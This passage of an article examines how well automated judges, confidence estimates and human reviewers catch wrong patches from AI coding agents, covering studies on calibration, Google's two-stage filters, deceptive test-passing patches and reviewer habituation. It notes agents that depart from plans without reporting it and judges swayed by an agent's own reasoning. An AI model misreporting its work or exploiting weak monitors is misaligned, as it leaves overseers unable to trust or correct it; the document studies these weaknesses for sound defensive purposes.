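Here x is the list of 48 numbers, w is a list of learned weights, and a is a learned constant. With so few weights, the model can learn from a few hundred runs. One version keeps all 48 numbers, and another drops those that don't help. The table compares the shorter version, on three sets of questions, with the agent's stated confidence and with a simpler method that averages the token probabilities in the last step and rescales them.

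| Questions | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Trained on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (hard science) | ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved far more than discrimination. On HLE, the calibration error almost disappeared, but the AUROC was only 0.03 higher than that of stated confidence. The trained model had mostly learned how often the agent fails on such questions, rather than which of its answers are wrong. The AUROC gains on the other two sets are more encouraging, because rescaling could not have produced them.

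The first and last steps most often gave the strongest signal. On GPQA, an unstable last step after a long chain of reasoning was an especially reliable sign of failure. On SimpleQA, useful signals came from all parts of the run.

A verifier trained on one kind of task can mislead on another. When the researchers trained one on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, its scores separated correct from incorrect answers as well as if it had been trained on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.64 in both cases. But the level of the scores was badly wrong, with an ECE of 0.50 instead of 0.03. Training on seven sets of questions at once worked better. On GAIA, a separate set of tasks that require planning and tools, the resulting verifier had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for one trained on GAIA, though its AUROC was lower, at 0.65 against 0.69.

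All eight sets ask for an answer rather than a patch, so it is unclear how well the method would work for repairs. It also needs token probabilities, which not every model provider supplies. The verifier has little to detect when an agent confidently misunderstands the task. In the *SPLASH* experiment, a model's uncertainty was only a weak sign that it was writing insecure code.

### Google's two filters

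Cambronero and colleagues also tested language models with no special training as filters. One filter decides from the bug report whether a repair is worth trying, and the other judges the finished patch. They followed the 174 human-reported bugs through both filters.

The repair agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the patch passed a hidden reproduction test from the real fix. The agent fixed 47 of the bugs at least once.

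The first filter uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, which reads the bug's title and description but none of the code. It predicts "success" or "failure", and the probability it gives to "success" is the score. The agent attempts the repair if the score is at least 50%.

The researchers improved this filter with five guidelines they derived from another 50 bugs. A bug is a good candidate if its report describes the problem clearly, points to the faulty code, suggests a small fix, explains how to reproduce the fault and contains everything the agent needs. The average success rate on the remaining bugs was 21% with these guidelines and 17% without them.

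The second filter works in four steps:

1. It rejects patches that don't build or that break tests directly dependent on the changed files.
2. It rejects patches if the last test that the agent ran had failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent changed. It writes a specification of a correct fix without seeing the patch.
4. In a second call, the model compares the patch with this specification. It also sees the bug report and the agent's test results, and it decides whether the patch fixes the bug.

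If the answer is no, the score is zero. If the answer is yes, the score is

score = exp((1/n) × Σₖ log pₖ)

where n is the number of tokens in the response and pₖ is the probability that the model gave to token k. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It isn't the probability that the patch is correct, but a team can use it to rank patches and show only those near the top.

The table shows the results after each filter. For each bug that still had patches, the researchers calculated the share that worked, then averaged these shares across the bugs. The last two columns multiply that average by the number of bugs to show what a developer could expect from reading one randomly chosen patch per bug.

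| Filters | Bugs left | Average success | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Bug report | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Bug report, and the judge says yes | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Bug report, and a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report, and a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

At the strictest setting, the developer sees far fewer wrong patches but loses about 13 of the 20 correct ones. Adding the judge to the bug-report filter initially raises the number of correct patches slightly, because the judge can discard failed attempts to fix a bug and leave a successful one.

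### The repairs that nobody sees

The bug-report filter causes most of the loss. The percentages in the paper imply that it kept 17 of the 47 fixable bugs and 21 of the 127 others. (These add up to 38, although the paper reports 39 bugs at this stage.) The agent would therefore never attempt 30 bugs it had shown it could fix.

As a yes-or-no signal, the filter has an AUROC of about 0.60, similar to that of the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected from agents before the work started. A filter can evidently double the success rate without predicting much better than the agents do, if its users accept losing most of the good repairs.

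The judge also rejects many correct patches. In a random sample of one correct patch per fixable bug, it approved 54%. Only 36% of the sampled patches scored in the top quarter, and 16% in the top tenth. The strictest setting leaves 12 bugs, so at least 35 of the 47 fixable ones never reach a developer.

If each review takes half an hour, reading one patch for each of the 174 bugs takes 87 hours and finds about 20 correct patches. Reading only the 12 patches that pass the strictest filter takes 6 hours and finds about 6. The extra 81 hours yield about 13 more repairs, at roughly 6 hours each, so a team should use the strictest filter only if a typical repair is worth less than about 6 hours of review. Reading everything would actually take somewhat less than 87 hours, because some of the 154 failures produced no patch to read.

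The 53% is also rough, because it comes from 12 bugs. The 174 bugs were easier than many in a real queue, since the researchers chose bugs with a known fix of fewer than 150 lines and a test to check it. Newer agents would probably fix more of them, though, which would make the unfiltered list more useful and losing repairs a bigger drawback.

The two filters worked better together than either did alone. The judge alone, giving yes-or-no verdicts, raised the average success rate only from 14% to 16%, while both filters together raised it to 29%. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model given a patch too readily judges that it works, whereas the judgment of a model given only the bug report depends on the report's quality. Reports that passed the first filter averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the rest, and contained more names from the code. Better bug reports might therefore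 recover some of the lost repairs, if they also help the agent.

### What the judge reads

The researchers also tried a judge without a specification. It read the agent's whole trajectory, including its reasoning and command results, so it had far more information about how the agent had reached its fix. It still approved 64% of the wrong patches, compared with 28% for the judge with the specification.

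Figures in an appendix suggest that the judge was even less selective than this. After the builds and tests had removed some patches, the judge that read the trajectory recognized only 7% of the remaining wrong ones and approved the other 93%. The corresponding figure for the judge with the specification was 42%. The lower figures in the main text probably include wrong patches that the tests had already rejected.

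A trajectory is partly an argument for the patch, because the agent explains what it thinks is wrong, makes a change that fits this explanation and interprets the results. If the judge accepts the explanation, the patch will usually look right. The specification gives the judge a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Konstantinou's finding about tests written independently of the code also suggests that such a standard is useful.

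The judge that read the trajectory was also too lenient in general, which is easier to correct. When the researchers accepted only the quarter of patches it scored highest, it passed 15% of the wrong patches, close to the 13% for the judge with the specification. For the top tenth, the figures were 6% and 4%. Its scores were therefore somewhat informative, even though it approved almost every patch. The specification still improved the ranking. The top tenth of patches had an average success rate of 29% when the judge had the specification and 22% when it did not.

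Both judges ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the patches, so the improvement came from changing what the model read, not from using a second model. A different model might catch more mistakes, but probably not all of them, because different models often make the same errors.

The specification can be wrong too. One bug report asked for whole numbers without decimal places when a user chose to spend points. The agent changed a constant, which removed the decimals everywhere. The specification named the right function but didn't limit the change to that one case, so the judge gave the patch a high score.

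### When the judge added nothing

The model judge was less useful for bugs that already had a reproduction test. Seventeen of the 50 sanitizer bugs were data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and the result depends on their timing. For these bugs, keeping only the patches that passed the reproduction test raised the average share of correct patches by a factor of 3.1. Adding the judge lowered that factor to between 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the cutoff.

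Cambronero and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining wrong patches added a lock, which makes one part of the program wait for another. A lock removes the race, so these patches pass both the test and the judge. But it can also make other work wait unnecessarily, so a Google developer might reject the patch.

The judge also did not help with the 13 bugs involving uninitialized values, where a program reads memory before anything has written to it. The test doubled the share of correct patches, while the judge left that share unchanged or lowered it slightly.

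Wrong patches that pass a good test are often harder to recognize than wrong patches in general. A judge can therefore seem accurate on all of an agent's patches but add little once the test has removed the obvious failures. Across all the sanitizer bugs, a strict cutoff raised the average success rate from 50% to 62% with the specification and 65% without it. But a developer who read four patches that had passed only the test had a 74% chance of finding a correct one, which was higher than the chance with four that had also passed the judge.

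The judge helped more with 198 crashes in Java programs that came with an error log but often no test. Filtering by its yes-or-no verdicts made little difference, but keeping only the proposals with scores in the top tenth raised the average success rate from 38% to 62%.

A second model's opinion is hardest to use when no other check is available. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the 722 manuscripts. The model's response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". One OpenAI model had rejected another's work, and only an expert or a formal proof could show which was right.

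### Asking the same model again

The weakest check is to ask the model that made a proposal whether the proposal is right. Telling the model to look for bugs lowers its confidence but may not help it separate good patches from bad ones.

Uncertainty estimates might still be useful during a run, by showing where the agent should try again. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, estimated uncertainty at each step of a repair and had the agent redo steps when uncertainty was high. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on SWE-Rebench, another collection of software tasks. The success rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, and runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. Extra attempts can help even when an agent makes them at the wrong steps, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates were good.

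*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports the opposite result for short Python functions. Regenerating the functions that a model seemed unsure about lowered accuracy in every configuration, by 3.23 to 9.68 percentage points, and the new versions often replaced correct code. The only method that reliably improved accuracy for all three models ran tests and used the results. Both losses are multiples of 1/31, so the experiment may have used as few as 31 functions, and the drop would then amount to only one to three functions. The result still shows that retrying is risky without a way to tell whether the new version is better.

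Training could make the model's own probabilities more honest. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose the following reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of success that the model states. The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer, and the second is a Brier penalty. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

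p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p, which earns it p². It also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be correct, because p² rises with p. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by submitting nonsense and stating a 0% chance of success.

Under the usual reward, an agent whose patch has a 30% chance of working earns 0.3 on average, whatever confidence it states. Under the new reward, it earns an average of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

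The reward also favours discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average reward is 0.41 if it states the right figure for each task, 0.25 if it always states 50%, and zero if it always claims to be certain. An agent that had learned only its overall success rate could therefore still increase its reward by distinguishing between tasks, an incentive that rescaling its scores after training would not provide.

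Someone still has to supply y during training. If y comes from tests that accept faulty patches, the agent learns to predict whether its patches will pass those tests rather than whether they work.

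## How well do human reviewers catch an agent's confident errors?

A person can catch an error that passes every test, because people know things that the tests don't cover. The engineer in the Trail of Bits example knew what inputs the crashing function would receive in practice. A reviewer may also know why a team built part of a system in an odd way, or why the user wants a change. Reviewers can log in to the running system or inspect the machine in person. They are also accountable for the result, which gives them a reason to check a risky change more carefully.

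But a reviewer who has the right knowledge doesn't always use it. Like an automated filter, a human reviewer rejects some good proposals and lets some bad ones through. Researchers can measure how often each happens only if they know which proposals were bad, so the best evidence comes from experiments with repair tools in which the researchers chose the patches.

### Debugging with a wrong patch in hand

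Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, asked 95 graduate students, software engineers and online workers to fix five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, participants got either the name of the faulty method, a good machine-made patch or a poor one. Both patches passed the project's tests, and the labels "good" and "poor" came from programmers' rankings in an earlier survey. One of the poor patches stopped a crash by deleting the line that crashed, which left an empty loop.

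Of the fixes that participants submitted, 48% were correct when they had only the location, 71% when they had a good patch and 33% when they had a poor one. A poor patch was therefore worse than no patch. If h is the share of good patches, showing patches to developers raises the number of correct fixes only if

0.71h + 0.33(1 − h) > 0.48

which requires h to be above about 39%. The average time per bug barely differed, at between 14.7 and 17.3 minutes, so a team watching the clock would not have noticed the harm.

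Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, ran a cleaner test with newer repair tools and stricter checks. Forty student developers, with a median of six years of programming experience, each worked on four of nine real bugs for about 30 minutes per bug. They saw no patch, a correct patch or a "deceptive" patch, which passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the bug. The researchers warned them that passing the tests did not prove a bug was fixed.

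| Patch shown | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passed the tests | Fix that failed the tests | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, machine-made | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the project's developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 80 because the two correct patches for one bug were identical, so nine sessions count in both.)

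Two-thirds of the people who saw a deceptive patch submitted a wrong fix that passed the tests. People shown a deceptive patch spent an average of 23.5 minutes on the task, almost as long as people with no patch, so they hadn't all just pasted it in. They also rated deceptive patches below correct ones, so they had noticed some difference in quality, but most did not act on it. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers were better at recognizing a deceptive patch, although all the participants were students.

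The share of correct fixes rose from 38% without a patch to 98% with a correct machine-made one. The paper's figure of a 14,000% increase in success refers to odds.

These rates give a rough estimate of what human review adds after the tests pass. Suppose 70% of an agent's passing patches are correct, the middle of the range Team Atlanta found for security fixes. If reviewers behaved like these students, 100 such patches would lead to about 74 correct fixes and 20 wrong ones that pass the tests. Review would raise the share of correct fixes among those that pass from 70% to 79%. Without patches, the students would produce about 38 correct fixes and 15 wrong ones that pass, and most of the other bugs would remain visibly unfixed. The patches would therefore help a lot, but reviewers would still miss many of the wrong ones.

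Offering a choice of patches may not solve the problem. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, recruited 12 developers to repair C programs. One group received five patches for each bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. This group did not gain the advantage the researchers had predicted.

### Is this automation bias?

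Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Eladawy's experiment doesn't isolate this bias, because participants didn't know whether a person or a tool had written the patch. People may stop checking a patch once it looks plausible, whoever wrote it, and passing tests are an obvious point at which to stop.

There is little evidence of automation bias specific to code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about time pressure on a pathology experiment and states that the setting was not software review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the bias could spread through a review process run by several agents. In this scenario, an agent links a small change to an unrelated issue, and the author accepts the link without checking it. Other agents then summarize the change incorrectly and choose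 reviewers with the wrong expertise. The scenario is plausible, but the system is only proposed, and nobody has measured how often such errors would happen.

There is better evidence that people infer too much from how a model writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the model's explanations. The questions were multiple-choice tests of knowledge or trivia. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

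People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

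The participants mostly lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves, so they relied mainly on the text. An engineer can inspect the code, but one who reads only an agent's report is in a similar position, and a longer report does not reduce the risk of missing an error.

Honest wording must also be based on a useful estimate. If an agent's recalibrated estimates are all close to the base rate, as GPT-5.2-Codex's were, every report will sound about equally doubtful. The reader will be less overconfident but still won't know which patches to distrust.

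### When a person and an AI do better together

A reviewer's final say helps only if the reviewer overrules the machine in the right cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, covering tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is

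g = (average result of the combination − average result of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If results are normally distributed, the second figure means that the combination beats the better single performer about 44% of the time.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

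| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the accuracy someone would have if they chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, assuming the two make errors independently. People came close to this limit with birds. With hotel reviews, they had little ability to judge the reviews or, apparently, to judge when the AI was right.

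In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. Judging finished patches is probably closer to the bird task for now, because a maintainer knows the project and agents' own estimates are often barely better than chance. As agents improve, a reviewer could become worse than the agent at judging certain kinds of patches, and overruling it on those patches would then do harm.

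Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor showing them an explanation made a significant difference in these experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found partly different results for generative AI across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Results were also better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

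These patterns could have other causes, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in many ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone, so the comparison with the better performer is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The main result is more trustworthy than the details because it matches what the researchers found by hand in 2024.

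### Reviewers who didn't write the code

Developers have traditionally learned how a system works by writing it. If they now mostly review what an agent writes, they may lose the knowledge that makes their review valuable. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a tic-tac-toe variant as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

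The agent group finished more of the task in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, a large difference. When the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from more complete code.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully tended to understand more. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next request. These groups were small, and the careful reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the experiment. Even they scored below the average of the chatbot group.

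Balepur and colleagues tested people's understanding but did not ask them to find errors. The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of question. The exception was the questions about how the page would behave if a piece of the code changed, which are probably the closest to judging a patch. The experiment is a good reason to worry about what reviewers will know in the long run, but it doesn't show that they miss more bugs.

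Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, measured missed bugs, though with only four people. The participants program industrial robots at AKE Technologies, a German company, and have 7 to 14 years of experience with the main tool for this work. They spent two days, eight weeks apart, on tasks modelled on their normal jobs. Each did every type of task once with an agent and once without, except for one person who missed the second day. For the debugging task, the team lead planted two syntax errors and six logic errors in a program, and the engineers had 30 minutes to fix them.

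| Day | Way of working | Engineers | Planted errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the agent | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | Without AI | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | With the agent | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | Without AI | 2 | 16 | 0 |

In total, the engineers left 15 of 24 errors uncorrected when they used the agent and 5 of 32 when they didn't. Practice can't fully explain the difference, because the engineer who used the agent on the second day left all six logic errors uncorrected.

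The team lead knew who had used the agent when he assessed the work. This seriously weakens his 1-to-5 ratings of the other tasks, but it matters less here because he was counting errors he had planted himself.

The setting also put the agent at a disadvantage. Customers' confidentiality rules required a model that ran on the company's own server, so the engineers used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model much weaker than the best current models. They were new to working with an agent in a text terminal, and asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma. The agent also had no access to the simulation in which engineers watch the robot move. One engineer pointed out that it had the code but no information about the real conditions around the robot.

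These engineers were skeptical of the agent. After the second day, they rated their agreement that it produced better results at an average of 1.67 out of 5. But people can also be wrongly confident without AI. On the first day, both engineers working without it reported that they had finished debugging before time ran out, but each had left at least one logic error.

### What approval rates can't show

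It's easy to count how often people approve an agent's work, but the approval rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a quarter of an agent's pull requests are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, or 30% overall. If approvals later rise to 37%, the share of good requests may have grown to 34% while the reviewers stayed just as strict. Or the requests may be no better, and the reviewers now approve 19% of the bad ones.

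A rise of about this size occurred on GitHub. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. The typical time between a request opening and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, though most of that was probably waiting time.

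Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They have two good arguments against simpler explanations. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the explanation that the agents were steadily improving.

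The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. Approvals usually need no comment, so more of them would reduce the number of comments even if people read every line as carefully as before. Users may also learn with experience which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, which could improve the requests they review. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

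Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, where people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

The 97% approval rate could result from either careless or perfect review. If 30 of 1,000 commands are harmful, a user who refuses 30 commands may have stopped all the harmful ones or none of them. Users responding to a permission request are also judging whether a command is safe to run, not whether the agent has found the right bug, so they can correctly approve every command in a debugging session that ends with a wrong diagnosis.

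Anthropic used the figure to argue for auto mode, in which the agent works without asking for approval of each action. It says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison was more about whether actions were safe than whether patches were correct. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a person clicking through hundreds of requests is a strong safeguard.

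Experienced users let an agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, summarizes a study by Anthropic in which new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, according to learn-anthropic's *measuring agent autonomy*. Some of the increase in sessions without approvals may come from people adjusting a cautious default to their taste, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study.

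Part of the rise in interruptions comes from the approval setting, because users who have switched off approvals can't refuse a command and have to interrupt to stop the agent. The rise could also mean that experienced users watch the whole run and step in where it matters. Fewer interventions aren't necessarily a bad sign. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

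On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions can prevent mistakes when the agent knows that something is unclear, but an agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask.

### Four ways to review

Few experiments have compared methods of reviewing agents' work directly, so the case for each method rests partly on related evidence.

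Checking the plan before the code lets a reviewer catch a misunderstanding early. In HULA, a coding agent from the project-management software company Atlassian, an engineer approves the agent's plan and later reviews its code. This order makes sense because a model that starts from a wrong diagnosis often writes a wrong patch, as in 1Password's experiment. A person who knows the purpose of a change can often see from a short plan that the agent is solving the wrong problem.

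A plan can't show whether the code will work as described, though, and a reviewer who has approved the plan may feel committed to it. Agents also depart from their plans and may not report it, so the second review has to start from the code. A high approval rate for plans wouldn't show that the first review works, for the same reason that a high approval rate for pull requests doesn't show that reviewing them works.

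Reproducing the fault first gives the reviewer better evidence than the agent's account of it. The reviewer triggers the bug in the old version, applies the patch and tries again. This catches patches that do nothing, but it didn't prevent wrong fixes in Eladawy's experiment, where students could run the failing tests whenever they liked. The researchers identified many of the wrong fixes by running extra tests that didn't depend on the patch. A reviewer can do the same on a small scale by checking for the fault in another way. In the earlier example of the enlarged buffer, counting the processed records would have exposed the bug that didn't show up when the crash was replayed.

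Reviewers might also do better if they decide what a correct fix should do before they read the agent's. In Eladawy's study, 27 of the 40 people who saw a deceptive patch submitted a wrong fix that passed the tests, compared with 6 of the 40 who saw no patch. A specification written in advance similarly helped Google's automated judge.

Fixing every bug before looking at the agent's fix would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and 15 of the 40 people without a patch never produced a fix. Writing two or three sentences about the likely cause and the expected behaviour takes much less work and shows where the reviewer and the agent disagree. If the reviewer expected a change in the code that counts records and the agent enlarged a buffer, one of them is wrong about the bug. It may be the reviewer, so the note is better used to raise questions than to reject patches.

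Reviewers who want evidence can ask the agent for the command it ran, its output and the line of code that causes the fault. A longer explanation is no substitute. Xu and colleagues found that extra points in a report helped readers only when they came with evidence. The reviewer still has to check that the evidence supports the claim, since a real error message proves little if the agent tested the wrong port.

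These methods catch different mistakes, so they can complement one another. Checking the plan catches a misunderstood request, triggering the fault in a second way catches a patch that only hides a symptom, and asking for evidence catches a claim the agent never tested. None reliably catches a side effect in a part of the system nobody thought about, which is where a maintainer's memory of past failures is most useful.

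### The case against reading every line

Line-by-line review has weaknesses that better habits may not fix. Reviewers get tired, fall behind and disagree with one another. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. Even researchers with plenty of time can differ about what counts as correct. In the 2014 experiment by Tao and colleagues, three people judged each submitted fix against a written description of the right behaviour. All three initially agreed on only 283 of the 337 fixes (84%), which rose to 326 after they discussed what the descriptions meant.

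An AI assistant doesn't necessarily help reviewers find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code, and the developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in the result. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and the pull requests took longer to close.

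Some engineers would therefore rather spend the time on tests, gradual releases and monitoring. A reviewer's attention protects one change, while a good test checks every later change as well. Gradual release also makes errors cheaper. Suppose an error would cost 100 hours if it reached every user. The team first releases each change to 1% of users, where an error costs 1 hour, and monitoring catches 80% of errors at that stage. The average loss from an error is then

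0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 hours

If 5% of changes contain such an error and a one-hour review catches half of them, review saves 2.5 hours per change without gradual release but only about half an hour with it, which is less time than the review takes. Consistent with this argument, the company that He and colleagues studied skipped many human reviews without a sudden drop in quality.

The calculation depends on monitoring that detects the error. A crash or a slow page shows up within minutes, but a program that processes a garbage record without raising an error may look healthy for months. A security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. Some damage is also irreversible even at a small scale. If a faulty change deletes data for 1% of users, reverting the change won't restore the data. An industrial robot that moves the wrong way can injure someone the first time it runs.

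Teams can relax line-by-line review most safely where failures are visible and easy to undo. Elsewhere, someone still has to decide what to test and what to monitor. Those decisions require the same knowledge of the system and its purpose as a good code review, and a team that has stopped reading its code may find them harder to make.
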